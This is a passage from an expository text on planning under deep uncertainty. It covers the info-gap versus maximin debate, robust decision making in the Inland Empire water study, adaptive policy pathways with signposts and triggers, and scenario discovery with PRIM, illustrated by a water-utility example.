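The shape of the sets can also determine the result. *Choosing ecosystem service investments that are robust to uncertainty across multiple parameters* (Chisholm and Wintle, 2012) compares conserving native vegetation with establishing an exotic timber plantation when carbon and water prices are uncertain. With equal relative uncertainty in the two prices, conservation is more robust above a certain required return, and the plantation is more robust below it. When the carbon price is much more uncertain than the water price, conservation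 becomes the more robust investment. Chisholm and Wintle advise analysts to use what they know about the relative uncertainties, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

In other cases the horizon hardly affects the choice. Arnold and colleagues (2014) studied management strategies for the Kuiseb River in Namibia, which flows only after erratic floods. Greater uncertainty about the floods reduced performance on both water supply and plant species survival, but it did not much change how the strategies compared on either objective.

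### Whether info-gap is a form of maximin

Ben-Haim's 2006 book calls info-gap "radically different" from all current theories of decision under uncertainty, as quoted in Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. But Sniedovich (2010) proves in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that info-gap's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin.

One way to show this is to let the planner choose a horizon as well as a plan. Define a payoff $\varphi(x,\alpha,s)$ that equals $\alpha$ if plan $x$ meets the requirement in future $s$, and 0 if it does not. Maximin then solves

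$$\max_{x,\,\alpha}\ \min_{s \in U(\alpha,\tilde{s})}\ \varphi(x,\alpha,s).$$

The worst payoff is $\alpha$ if the plan passes everywhere in $U(\alpha,\tilde{s})$, and 0 if it fails anywhere. The best payoff a plan can guarantee is therefore its robustness. For plan A and a requirement of 80, a horizon of 10 guarantees a payoff of 10, but at a horizon of 11 the worst payoff is 0 because the set then includes a 16 percent fall in inflow.

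Ben-Haim replies that the two strategies cannot be identical, because they sometimes select different plans. Suppose the utility believes that the horizon is 10, so inflow will fall by between 0 and 15 percent, and it needs a reliability of 86. Maximin compares the worst results, 80 for A and 83.5 for B, and selects B. Info-gap selects A, because its robustness is 4 and B's is 1.7. Neither plan can guarantee 86 over the whole range, so Ben-Haim would choose the one that achieves it over more of the range. He adds that a planner who has no idea what the horizon is cannot use maximin.

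Ben-Haim and Sniedovich define maximin differently, and each is right under his own definition. Ben-Haim means choosing the option whose worst performance over a set fixed in advance is best, while Sniedovich means any problem with that mathematical form, whatever the payoff. Ben-Haim concedes much of the formal point. He accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by supposing that the planner believed in a suitable horizon, and that algorithms for one problem often solve the other. Optimisation researchers now treat the link as routine. According to *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023), Jaillet and colleagues (2022) showed that classical robust optimisation problems can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still meets a target.

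The objection therefore refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it does not show that the method leads to bad decisions. A utility with a legal minimum for reliability has good reason to fix the threshold first, even if the mathematics is Wald's. The more serious consequence is that info-gap depends on a single bad case, the failure nearest to the estimate, just as maximin depends on the worst future in the set.

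### Failures near a poor estimate

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, calls info-gap robustness a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure from about 1962. Engineers use it to measure how far they can disturb a system from its normal state before it begins to break down. It suits small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be badly wrong. Sniedovich objects that the truth is then no more likely to lie near the estimate than anywhere else, so testing the surrounding neighbourhood reveals little about the whole range.

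To illustrate the problem, suppose a new plan C replaces the desalination plant among the utility's options. Plan C relies on the existing reservoir until inflow has fallen by 7 percent, and on a contract to buy water that takes effect at 8 percent. Its reliability is at least 80 for every fall in inflow from 0 to 40 percent, except between 7 and 8 percent.

| Plan | Robustness with an estimate of 5 | Robustness with an estimate of 20 | Share of the range 0 to 40 that passes |
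|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | fails at the estimate | 37.5% |
| B | **21.7** | 6.7 | 66.7% |
| C | 2 | **12** | **97.5%** |

With an estimate of 5, the expanding set reaches plan C's gap at a horizon of 2, so plan C scores 2. Plan A scores 10, although it fails in every future drier than 15. Moving the estimate to 20 lifts plan C from last place to first. If the original 5 was little more than a guess, info-gap analysis rejected plan C because of that guess.

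Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, arguing that an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually expands without limit. He is right about the family, but the robustness score uses only the part up to the first failure. Plan C would still score 2 whether it failed or performed perfectly in every future beyond 8.

He also says that the analysis does not assume the estimate is correct, because it measures how wrong the estimate can be before the plan stops giving adequate results. Plan C gives adequate results for almost any error except one of 2 to 3 points on the dry side. Info-gap analysis shows only that any error up to 2 points is safe, which is a sound guarantee but leaves out most of what the utility would want to know.

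In his most substantial reply, Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems", which identify conditions under which any change that makes a plan more robust also raises its probability of success, even though nobody knows that probability. Plans A and B satisfy one simple condition of this kind. Each passes up to some level of dryness and fails beyond it, so the more robust plan passes in every future in which the other does. It must therefore be at least as likely to succeed, however probable each future is.

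Plan C does not fit this pattern. Plan A is more likely to succeed than plan C only if a fall of between 7 and 8 percent is more likely than a fall of more than 15 percent. A planner with good reason to trust the estimate of 5 might believe this, but one who regards 5 as a wild guess has no grounds to. Ben-Haim insists that an info-gap model "entails no statement about the likelihood" of the possibilities in its sets. A planner who prefers plan A to plan C because of an info-gap analysis is therefore relying on a judgement about likelihood that the model does not contain.

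### What survives of the objections

Mark Burgman, an ecologist and one of Regan's co-authors, offered a more modest defence in 2008, quoted in Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008). He argued that managers eventually have to commit to a particular decision, such as which land to buy for a reserve, and then want to know how far reality can depart from the model behind the decision before performance becomes unacceptable. This is a sensible use of a local test. Sniedovich replies that ecologists had not been using the theory this way, since their papers, including Regan and colleagues' own, present it as a way to choose under severe uncertainty.

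Hayes, Barry, Hosack and Peters reviewed the ecological applications of info-gap in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). In passages that Sniedovich reproduces in *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2013), they name four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in the error model, and the ad hoc introduction of plausibility. They advise ecologists to weigh the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than adopt it by default. They accept the core of Sniedovich's mathematical case, but their verdict is milder than his, which is that info-gap is a "voodoo decision theory".

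Of the four concerns, the one about plausibility most weakens the theory's central claim. Hayes warned in a 2011 report that analysts who use info-gap to avoid specifying probabilities may still have to specify how plausible different parameter values are. The 2013 review calls appeals to plausibility incompatible with the theory's core premise. Plan C shows why users make them anyway. Unless they believe the truth is probably near the estimate, they have little reason to care more about a failure at 7 than about one at 30.

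The concern about locality applies whenever a plan can fail near the estimate and recover further away. It matters little if performance declines steadily in one direction, as it does for plans A and B. Analysts can check which case applies by simulating each plan across the whole plausible range, but this requires them to specify that range, which is the kind of set info-gap was meant to do without.

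Sensitivity to the estimate and the shape of the sets is easier to manage. Analysts can repeat the calculation with other estimates and shapes, as Chisholm and Wintle did with their two prices, and publish the cases where the ranking changes. Readers can learn little from a robustness score if they don't know the estimate and shape behind it.

### Use since 2022

Researchers still use the method despite the dispute. Smith, Bekessy and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing with the risk of fire in carbon sequestration strategies*, used it to test whether uncertainty about carbon storage should change what investors plant. They found that long-term fire risk probably outweighs the apparent profit advantage of storing carbon in fast-growing, single-species plantations rather than diverse forests. In energy research, *Risk-Constrained Community Battery Utilisation Optimisation for Electric Vehicle Charging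 with Photovoltaic Resources* (2024) applies the method to uncertain solar output and electricity demand.

In *Info-Gap Theory*, a talk at the University of Denver, Ben-Haim (2025) presented the theory as a help with "innovation dilemmas", in which a new policy looks better than the standard one but people know less about it. Sniedovich had complained in a 2022 review that Ben-Haim ignored well-documented criticism in a 2019 chapter. Ben-Haim's own list of foundational work, the Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, has no entry titled as a reply to that review, and its newest entry dates from 2023.

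Public planners seem to use info-gap rarely. *Lost in Projection* (Curran, Hardaway and Logan, 2026) examined 39 climate risk assessments, mostly from coastal cities, and found 24 decisions based on some account of future sea level. Only two used ideas from planning under deep uncertainty. One relied on a general notion of robustness and the other on adaptive pathways, which let planners switch actions as conditions change.

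Curran and colleagues recommend info-gap among other tools, but they describe its most robust plan as the one that loses the least utility for each increment of uncertainty. By that test, plan B would always beat plan A, since B loses 0.3 points of reliability for each point of lost inflow and A loses a full point. Under Ben-Haim's definition, A is more robust whenever the required reliability is above 85, because A starts from a higher predicted level and the requirement leaves B almost no margin.

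## Robust decision making and adaptive plans

An info-gap score depends on the first failure that analysts meet as they move away from a best estimate. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, tests a plan across the whole range of futures that planners consider plausible. Its users also work out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, then change the plan to cope with them.

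### Testing a plan and changing it

Ordinary risk analysis fixes the probabilities first and then recommends the option with the best expected result. In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan, often one that an agency already has, and discuss how likely a future is only once they know that it matters to the decision. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* divides the work into five steps:

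1. Frame the decision by listing the uncertain factors, the options, the model that links them to results, and the measures of success.
2. Simulate each option in many futures.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails, usually with a search algorithm.
4. Compare the options and their trade-offs.
5. Add new futures or revise the options, then return to the simulations.

Plan C from the info-gap example shows why the last step matters. Analysts who simulate the whole range find that the plan fails only between 7 and 8 percent, so the utility can ask for a contract that starts at 7 percent. The revised plan passes everywhere in the range. Info-gap analysis ranked the original plan last when the best estimate was 5 percent, but it would rank the revised plan first.

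The analysts can find the gap only if they sample it. It covers one fortieth of the range, so 20 futures drawn at random would miss it about 60 percent of the time, and 100 would still miss it about 8 percent of the time. The problem gets worse with many uncertain factors. In Robalino and Lempert's study of carbon taxes, the full space of possibilities was too large to simulate, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations to represent it. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that analysts then search the full space for counterexamples to their recommendation, and repeat the analysis if they find any.

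The result also depends on which options people think of testing. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, describe an extension of the method in which a computer generates the options. The original version searched for options that do best in a single reference future, then tested them in other futures. That can miss an option that is slightly worse in the reference future but much more robust elsewhere. On the Lake Problem, they searched under several contrasting futures instead and found more robust options and a wider variety of trade-offs.

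### The Inland Empire study

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled wastewater use more than sixfold by then. The agency was confident the plan would work in the past climate but had not considered a different one. *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) tested the plan and eight alternatives.

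Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, gives the main uncertain factors, with ranges from the project's earlier workshops.

| Uncertain factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Change in summer temperature, 2000 to 2030 | +0.1 to +2.1 °C |
| Change in winter precipitation, 2000 to 2030 | −19% to +8% |
| Change in natural percolation into groundwater | −20% to 0% |
| New conservation | −5% to +20% |
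| Effect of climate change on imported water | weak to strong |
| The agency's recycling goal | missed to exceeded |
| The agency's goal for replenishing groundwater | missed to exceeded |

The climate ranges came from scientists working with the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who combined 21 global climate models under one emissions scenario. They gave more weight to models that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the other models. They then resampled local weather records to produce hundreds of monthly sequences with the projected trends. *Developing and applying uncertain global climate change projections for regional water management* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) estimated that by 2040 such changes could cut the area's local supply by up to 40 percent and raise outdoor demand by up to 10 percent.

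The researchers asked the agency's planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet the recycling and replenishment goals. RAND's summary of the study, *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), describes the other assumptions only as plausible.

The climate ranges are the best supported, but they are probably too narrow for this kind of test. Giving weight to agreement between models reduces the influence of the outliers that would widen the set, and using a single emissions scenario leaves out part of the uncertainty.

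The team simulated each plan in 200 futures. For each future it added the cost of supplying water until 2040 to the cost of any shortages, which it priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. A plan failed if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20 percent more than the agency would expect to pay if all its planning assumptions held.

The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures, but this doesn't mean it has a 60 percent chance of failing, because the team included only futures in which precipitation declines. Earlier simulations had shown that the plan performs well if the climate stays the same or becomes wetter, so adding wetter futures would have lowered the failure rate.

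The analysis of failures was more useful to the agency than the count. High costs were likely when a sharp fall in precipitation coincided with a large drop in imports due to climate change and with less water percolating into the ground. According to Lempert, these three factors explained 70 percent of the high-cost cases. In an earlier workshop, the researchers had used four hand-built scenarios that combined two climates with the agency either meeting or missing its goals. In the hot, dry climate, shortages occurred in 19 percent of years if the agency met its goals and 42 percent if it missed them, which drew attention to the goals. The larger analysis measured cost and drew attention to imports and percolation, which the four scenarios did not vary separately.

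All eight alternatives kept the 2005 plan and added to it. Four made a fixed set of improvements at the start, such as increasing efficiency or capturing more storm water. The other four were adaptive. The agency would monitor its reserve (available supply minus demand) and take further action if its five-year average fell below a set level.

| Plan | Futures in which it failed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
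| 2005 plan, never changed | nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan, with updates when the reserve falls | about 30 |
| 2005 plan with every improvement made at once | almost none |

The second row is the study's best argument for adaptive planning, since the agency would spend nothing extra until its reserve declined. The argument depends on the agency acting whenever the reserve falls below the set level, as it always does in the simulation.

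Making every improvement at once worked best. RAND notes that it would probably also save money, because the agency expected local water to become cheaper than imports, but that managers might still find that acting so early takes too much staff time and political goodwill. The agency chose to invest more in efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later. Most utilities will face a harder choice, because protecting against a dry future usually raises costs if the future turns out to be mild.

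Workshop participants strongly agreed that they could use the results in planning, but strongly disagreed that the method was easy to explain to decision-makers. After the last workshop, 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious to them.

### The same problem under two methods

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both robust decision making and info-gap analysis to choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. In that problem, warming might set off an abrupt change at an unknown threshold, and policymakers could learn about the threshold over time. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) reproduces the abstract of a draft, which reports that the methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Matrosov and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods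 on London's water supply.

Hall and colleagues attribute the differences to the order of the analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the handling of imprecise probabilities. The treatment of gains has little to do with the uncertainty sets. Info-gap analysis has a separate measure for better-than-expected outcomes, called opportuneness, while users of robust decision making often score plans by regret.

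The order of the analysis affects which futures count, because robust decision making includes the futures beyond a plan's first failure and info-gap analysis does not. The two methods can therefore give opposite rankings when a plan fails close to the estimate but succeeds again farther away, as plan C does.

Sniedovich objects that the draft compared only four strategies and its uncertainty set contained only 2,662 possibilities, so a computer could easily have tested every strategy in every possibility. He is right that there is little reason to stop at the first failure in a set that small. A local analysis could still be useful if the draft's authors trusted their estimate, but they would need to explain why they trusted it.

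McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) found in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* that more robust strategies invest more in cutting emissions early. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* that robustness favours faster cuts.

### Signposts and triggers

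Planners may test a fixed plan carefully and still encounter a future outside the set they tested it against. They address this mainly with adaptive plans, in which they commit to a few actions now, decide what to monitor, and prepare later actions in case conditions change.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the best-known version of adaptive planning. An action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when this happens, called the action's sell-by date, varies from one future to another. Planners simulate each action in many futures to estimate its range of sell-by dates, then draw a map, like a metro map, of the other actions they could switch to. A pathway is one route through the map. Planners monitor quantities called signposts to see whether the plan is still on course, and start a prepared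 action when a signpost reaches a value called a trigger.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to much of the Netherlands. Their scenarios for 2100 included a sea level 35 to 85 centimetres higher, summer rainfall between 19 percent lower and 2.8 percent higher, and a population of 12 or 24 million instead of 16 million. They estimated that the current policy would supply enough water for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 0.1 metres, which existing structures allow, would be enough until some time between 2050 and 2060. Raising it by 0.6 metres would be enough until some time between 2070 and 2090, and raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough until after 2100.

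The government therefore does not need to decide yet how far to raise the lake. It can begin with more efficient water use, which the researchers expect to appeal to people who favour state control, environmental protection or free markets. Meanwhile, it can restrict building around the lake so that a higher level remains possible.

The dates are rough because Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgement and earlier model results, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. They add that, based on newer results, the current policy has a sell-by date of about 50 years if the country accepts a water shortage once in ten years. Planners can correct such errors if they monitor conditions and have not committed to a single large project in advance.

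Water agencies have adopted parts of this approach. In the Metropolitan Water District case, RAND described how to monitor the investments already planned but did not formally develop alternatives. Miro (2022), in *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water*, tested another Californian district's supplies in 1,872 futures and identified signposts that demand might soon exceed supply.

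### Whether the warning comes in time

Monitoring helps only if planners can still act when the warning comes. If an action takes $L$ years to complete, the trigger has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{trigger}} + L \le t_{\text{fail}},$$

where $t_{\text{fail}}$ is the year in which the current plan stops meeting its objectives. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that most actions need such a lead time, and that natural variation can hide a change in the climate, especially a change in extremes. Measured peak river flows, for example, are a poor guide to whether floods are becoming more severe, because the flows vary so much and the records are short.

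Suppose the water utility has adopted plan A. The plan's reliability is 95 minus the percentage fall in inflow, and it must stay at 80 or above. A second source would take ten years to build. Because inflow varies from year to year, the utility monitors average inflow over the past 20 years and starts building when that average has fallen by 5 percent.

| Actual fall in inflow | Trigger reached | Second source ready | Plan A drops below 80 | Reliability just before the source opens |
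|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | year 20 | year 30 | after year 30 | 80 |
| 1 point a year | year 14 | year 24 | after year 15 | 71 |

The trigger is exactly right for the slower decline and about nine years late for the faster one. The utility chose the trigger by assuming a rate of change, so the adaptive plan has its own uncertainty set.

A five-year average would reach the trigger in year 7 or 8 of the faster decline, shortening the period of failure to two or three years, but it would also cause more false alarms. If yearly inflows vary independently around a stable mean, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, then at any given time the five-year average has about a 29 percent chance of being at least 5 percent below that mean, compared with about 13 percent for the 20-year average.

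Planners can reduce the problem by choosing signposts that change gradually. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest land use, population and sea level, which are easier to track than floods or droughts. Planners can also shorten the lead time by preparing early, for instance by designing replacement sluices and dams to cope with a different lake level. If neither is possible, it is safer to act before any warning, as the Inland Empire agency did with its efficiency measures.

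A future that nobody included in the set is harder to plan for. Haasnoot and colleagues say their method produces plans that can deal with unforeseen conditions, but a signpost chosen for one danger may not respond to another. A utility that monitors only rainfall will get no warning if a court ruling cuts its imports. The Inland Empire agency's reserve is a better signpost for such surprises because it falls whether the cause is drought, lost imports or unexpected demand. But it falls only once the damage has begun, which leaves less time to respond.

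## Scenario discovery and the conditions under which plans fail

A utility can choose a useful signpost only if it knows which conditions make its plan fail. Planners can find these conditions on a graph when only one factor is uncertain, but they need a search algorithm when there are nine or fifty. Researchers at RAND developed this kind of search, called scenario discovery, in the early 2000s. It produces a short description of the conditions, such as "the plan fails if inflow falls by more than 5 percent and demand grows by more than 5 percent".

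*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) explains that participants in older scenario exercises often reduced a long list of uncertain factors to a few large trends before studying the consequences, and so lost interesting combinations. In scenario discovery, analysts vary all the factors together and shorten the list afterwards, when they can see which ones affect the plan.

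### Peeling slices off a box

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It describes a group of futures by a box, meaning a set of upper and lower limits on some of the uncertain factors. The steps are:

1. Label each simulated future 1 if the plan fails in it and 0 if the plan passes.
2. Start with a box that contains every future.
3. For each numerical factor, consider removing a thin slice from the top or bottom of its range, typically 5 or 10 percent of the futures still in the box. For a factor that consists of categories, consider removing each category.
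4. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Repeat until only a small number of futures remain.
5. Try pasting slices back on, as long as the share of failures does not drop.
6. Choose one box from the sequence.

The last step is a human judgement, and analysts base it mainly on two measures. If $F$ is the group of futures in which the plan fails and $B$ is the group inside the box, then

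$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap B|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{|F \cap B|}{|B|},$$

where the bars mean "the number of futures in". Coverage is the share of all failures that fall in the box, and density is the share of futures in the box that are failures. Analysts also prefer boxes that limit few factors, because people find them easier to understand. Nothing in the procedure requires the members of the set to be futures, so it could also search a set of candidate reward functions.

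Suppose the water utility tests plan A against growth in demand as well as falling inflow, and each percent of growth lowers reliability by one point. Reliability is then $95 - d - g$, where $d$ is the percentage fall in inflow and $g$ is the percentage growth in demand. The utility still requires 80, so the plan fails when $d + g$ exceeds 15. If planners sample both factors evenly from 0 to 15, the plan fails in half the futures.

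With slices of 5 percent, the bottom slice for inflow contains the futures in which inflow falls by less than 0.75 percent. The plan fails in only 2.5 percent of them, so removing the slice raises density from 50 to 52.5 percent and barely reduces coverage. The algorithm then removes the bottom slice for demand and continues to alternate between the two factors.

| Futures in the box | Coverage | Density |
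|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 50% |
| $d$ and $g$ both above 3 | 92% | 72% |
| $d$ and $g$ both above 5 | 78% | 88% |
| $d$ and $g$ both above 7.5 | 50% | 100% |

No box here scores 100 percent on both density and coverage, because the plan starts to fail along a diagonal line and the sides of a PRIM box are always parallel to the axes. A utility that wants to avoid false alarms should choose a box with high density, and one that worries about missing a failure should choose a box with high coverage.

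### The cost of a renewable-energy target

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the Box*, applied the method to a proposal that the United States get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would become unacceptably expensive. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, who reused the data, list the nine factors Bryant and Lempert varied.

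| Uncertain factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Distribution of the feedstock supply | 0 to 1 |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton |
| Elasticity of oil supply (its response to price) | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.2 to −0.8 |
| Electricity produced alongside biofuel | 0 to 2 kWh per gallon |
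| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10% to +10% |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 per ton |

Bryant and Lempert simulated 882 futures, spread evenly over these ranges. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, uses the same data. The policy is too expensive in 89 of the futures, or about 10 percent. With slices of 10 percent, the algorithm finds a box of 45 futures, and the policy is too expensive in all of them. The box's density is therefore 45/45, or 100 percent, and its coverage is 45/89, or about 51 percent. Outside the box, the policy is too expensive in 44 of 837 futures, or about 5 percent.

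The box contains one twentieth of the futures and half the failures, but it limits six of the nine factors, which makes it hard to explain to a committee. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each covering two or three uncertainties. An analyst could follow that advice by going back along the sequence to a larger box that limits fewer factors, though a smaller share of the futures in it would be failures. To describe the other 44 failures, the analyst could remove the futures already in the box and run the search again.

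### What readers can conclude from a box

Officials who disagree about the future can all accept a description of this kind because it does not include how likely the conditions are. They can then apply their own probabilities. This is the main attraction of scenario discovery under deep uncertainty, and the Bureau of Reclamation describes the droughts that would endanger Lake Powell in a similar way. However, how much people can conclude from such a description depends on its coverage and density.

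Let $q$ be the probability that a reader assigns to the box. The reader's probability that the plan will fail is

$$P(\text{fail}) = q\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{in the box}) + (1-q)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{outside it}).$$

Suppose $q$ is the probability that conditions fall inside the box. The plan's probability of failure is at least $q$ if it fails everywhere in the box, and at most $q$ if it never fails outside the box. When both are true, the probability of failure equals $q$, and the reader needs no other probabilities.

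The box for the renewable-energy policy has a density of 100 percent, meaning that the policy cost too much in all 45 simulated futures inside it. A reader who gives the box's six conditions a 30 percent chance can therefore treat roughly 30 percent as the minimum chance of excessive cost. The true minimum is slightly lower because the algorithm set the box's limits to fit those 45 futures, and the policy would probably be affordable in some futures inside the box that nobody simulated.

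With a lower density, $q$ may not help much. The utility's box in which $d$ and $g$ are both above 5 has a density of 88 percent, but only if all the futures in it count equally. A reader who is sure that both numbers will be between 5 and 7.5 is also sure that the future lies in the box. But plan A passes in every future this reader considers possible, because $d$ and $g$ add up to at most 15. For this reader the chance of failure is zero, so quoting the 88 percent would be badly misleading.

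### How the sampled ranges change the conditions

The analysts' choice of ranges can also change which factors define the box. Suppose the utility tests inflow declines of up to 30 percent instead of 15 and changes nothing else. Plan A now fails in 75 percent of the futures, and the single condition "inflow falls by more than 7.5 percent" has coverage and density of about 92 percent each. Over the original range, that condition has only 75 percent on both, and analysts would want to add a condition on demand. Over the wider range they would probably leave demand out, and the utility might stop monitoring it, although demand growth harms the plan as much as before.

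Quinn and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they tested hundreds of water rights holders in the Upper Colorado River Basin against their four sets of futures. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, how shortages were distributed among users and which factors to monitor could both vary starkly from one set to another. In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) describe the changes in ranges, critical factors and robustness scores as dramatic.

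Another problem, besides the ranges, is that analysts usually sample each factor independently, as if a hot year were no more likely to be dry than a cool one. If low inflow and high demand tend to occur together, an independent sample contains too few futures in which both are severe, which are the futures where plan A is least reliable. Patrick Reed, Quinn's co-author, concluded in a piece for the DMDU Society that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and that analysts should experiment with the design of the sample as well as with the futures in it.

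Reed also describes later work by Hadjimichael and colleagues, who added changes in human demand to the Upper Colorado analysis. Holders of senior rights, who have first claim on the water, were not always less vulnerable to shortage, and neighbouring farmers with similar rights could be vulnerable to quite different conditions. A single box for all of agriculture would hide those differences.

Reis and Shortridge tested the effect of the distributions more directly in their Ethiopian study. They drew the climate factors and two economic factors from uniform and normal distributions and from a wider version of each. They scored each reservoir option on how much of farmers' water demand it met and on its net present value, then ran scenario discovery on the most robust option. Ciullo and colleagues report that the distribution affected both which factors were critical and the limits on those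 factors.

Reis and Shortridge recommend wide, uniform ranges, which is good advice for finding failures because no algorithm can find one outside the range that analysts sample. But a wide range does not make the resulting description neutral. In the utility's case, widening the range made demand seem unimportant. Analysts could sample widely and then repeat the search on narrower parts of the range to check whether the same factors still matter.

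### Applying different probabilities to the same simulations

Ciullo and colleagues offer a more complete way for readers to use their own probabilities. Suppose analysts drew $n$ futures from a distribution with density function $h$, and a reader believes in a different one, $f$. (Density here has its usual statistical meaning, not PRIM's.) The reader can give each simulated future $s_i$ a weight of $f(s_i)/h(s_i)$ and estimate the chance of failure as

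$$P(\text{fail}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(s_i)}{h(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the plan fails in } s_i],$$

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no computing, because nobody has to run the model again.

They tried it on 115 kilometres of the Po in northern Italy, using floods with a 1 in 500 chance in any year. The main unknown was how high the water has to rise before a levee breaks. Engineers can estimate this from the common causes of failure, but in 2014 a levee on a tributary, the Secchia, broke in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it. The researchers therefore sampled the breaking point of each of the 52 levee stretches evenly between the top of the levee and two metres below it.

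The researchers ran 4,500 simulations. For each area, they counted a simulation as a failure if its damage was in the worst quarter of results for the existing levees. They searched 59 factors with PRIM, and in the area with the most damage, the box limited four of them: the breaking points of two levee stretches, the volume of water in the Po, and a parameter for how much damage a given depth of water does to houses. They used these results to pick seven stretches that the authorities could raise or strengthen, and simulated both measures.

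Finally, they reweighted the results for 15 different beliefs about the levees, with average breaking points from 0.6 to 1.3 metres below the top. Five areas flooded under the existing levees. In two of them, the same measure came first under even sampling and under all 15 beliefs. In a third, strengthening came first under even sampling, with an 81 percent chance of avoiding failure against 75 percent for raising, but raising came first under all 15 beliefs. In the last two, raising was best under beliefs that the levees were weak, and doing nothing was best under beliefs that they were strong.

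In the Lake Problem experiment, McPhail and colleagues found that rankings mostly stayed similar when they resampled within fixed ranges. The ranges were also fixed on the Po, but the leading measure changed in three of the five areas. In two of those three, the leading measures had been only two percentage points apart under even sampling. The weights matter most when results are this close and the measures succeed in different futures, as they do here because a stronger levee on one stretch can send more water over another.

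Reweighting cannot supply futures that analysts left out. A reader who thinks a levee might break with the water three metres below the top will find no simulations of that to weight. If a reader concentrates probability in a small part of the range, the estimate depends on the few simulations that fall there.

### Unstable boxes and their repairs

Even when everyone accepts the ranges and the sampling, a fresh sample of the same size can produce a different box. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, trace this to the small number of futures in each slice. If analysts start with $N$ futures and remove a fraction $\alpha$ at each step, the slice they consider after $j$ steps contains about $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j N$ futures. The estimated share of failures in a slice of $n$ futures has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, where $\mu$ is the true share.

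In the renewable-energy case, the first slice contains 88 futures. Reaching a box of 45 futures takes about 28 steps, and by then each slice contains only about five. If the plan fails in half of all possible futures in a slice, a sample of five could easily include one failure, or four, so chance may strongly affect the last few limits on the box.

*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, a 2018 presentation, reports how often each of these nine factors reappeared in repeat analyses. In repeats that matched the original box's density, the backstop price of biomass reappeared every time, and even the least stable factors reappeared 80 percent of the time. In repeats that matched the box's coverage, the factors reappeared 50 to 70 percent of the time. These percentages barely separate the important factors from the others, which fits the presentation's claim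 that PRIM tends to overfit, or treat chance patterns as real.

As one remedy, Bryant and Lempert tested whether chance alone could explain the apparent benefit of limiting each factor. The presentation proposes discarding any box with a limit that fails this test. It also suggests running PRIM on many small combinations of factors and keeping only the boxes that no other box beats on every measure.

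Arzamasov and Böhm instead add data. They train a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether a simulation would end in failure. The forest can label thousands of new futures with little computation, and PRIM then searches them. In tests on an electricity-grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. The gain depends on the forest's accuracy. Labelling more futures reduces random error, but if the forest is wrong about some region, PRIM will consistently put the box in the wrong place.

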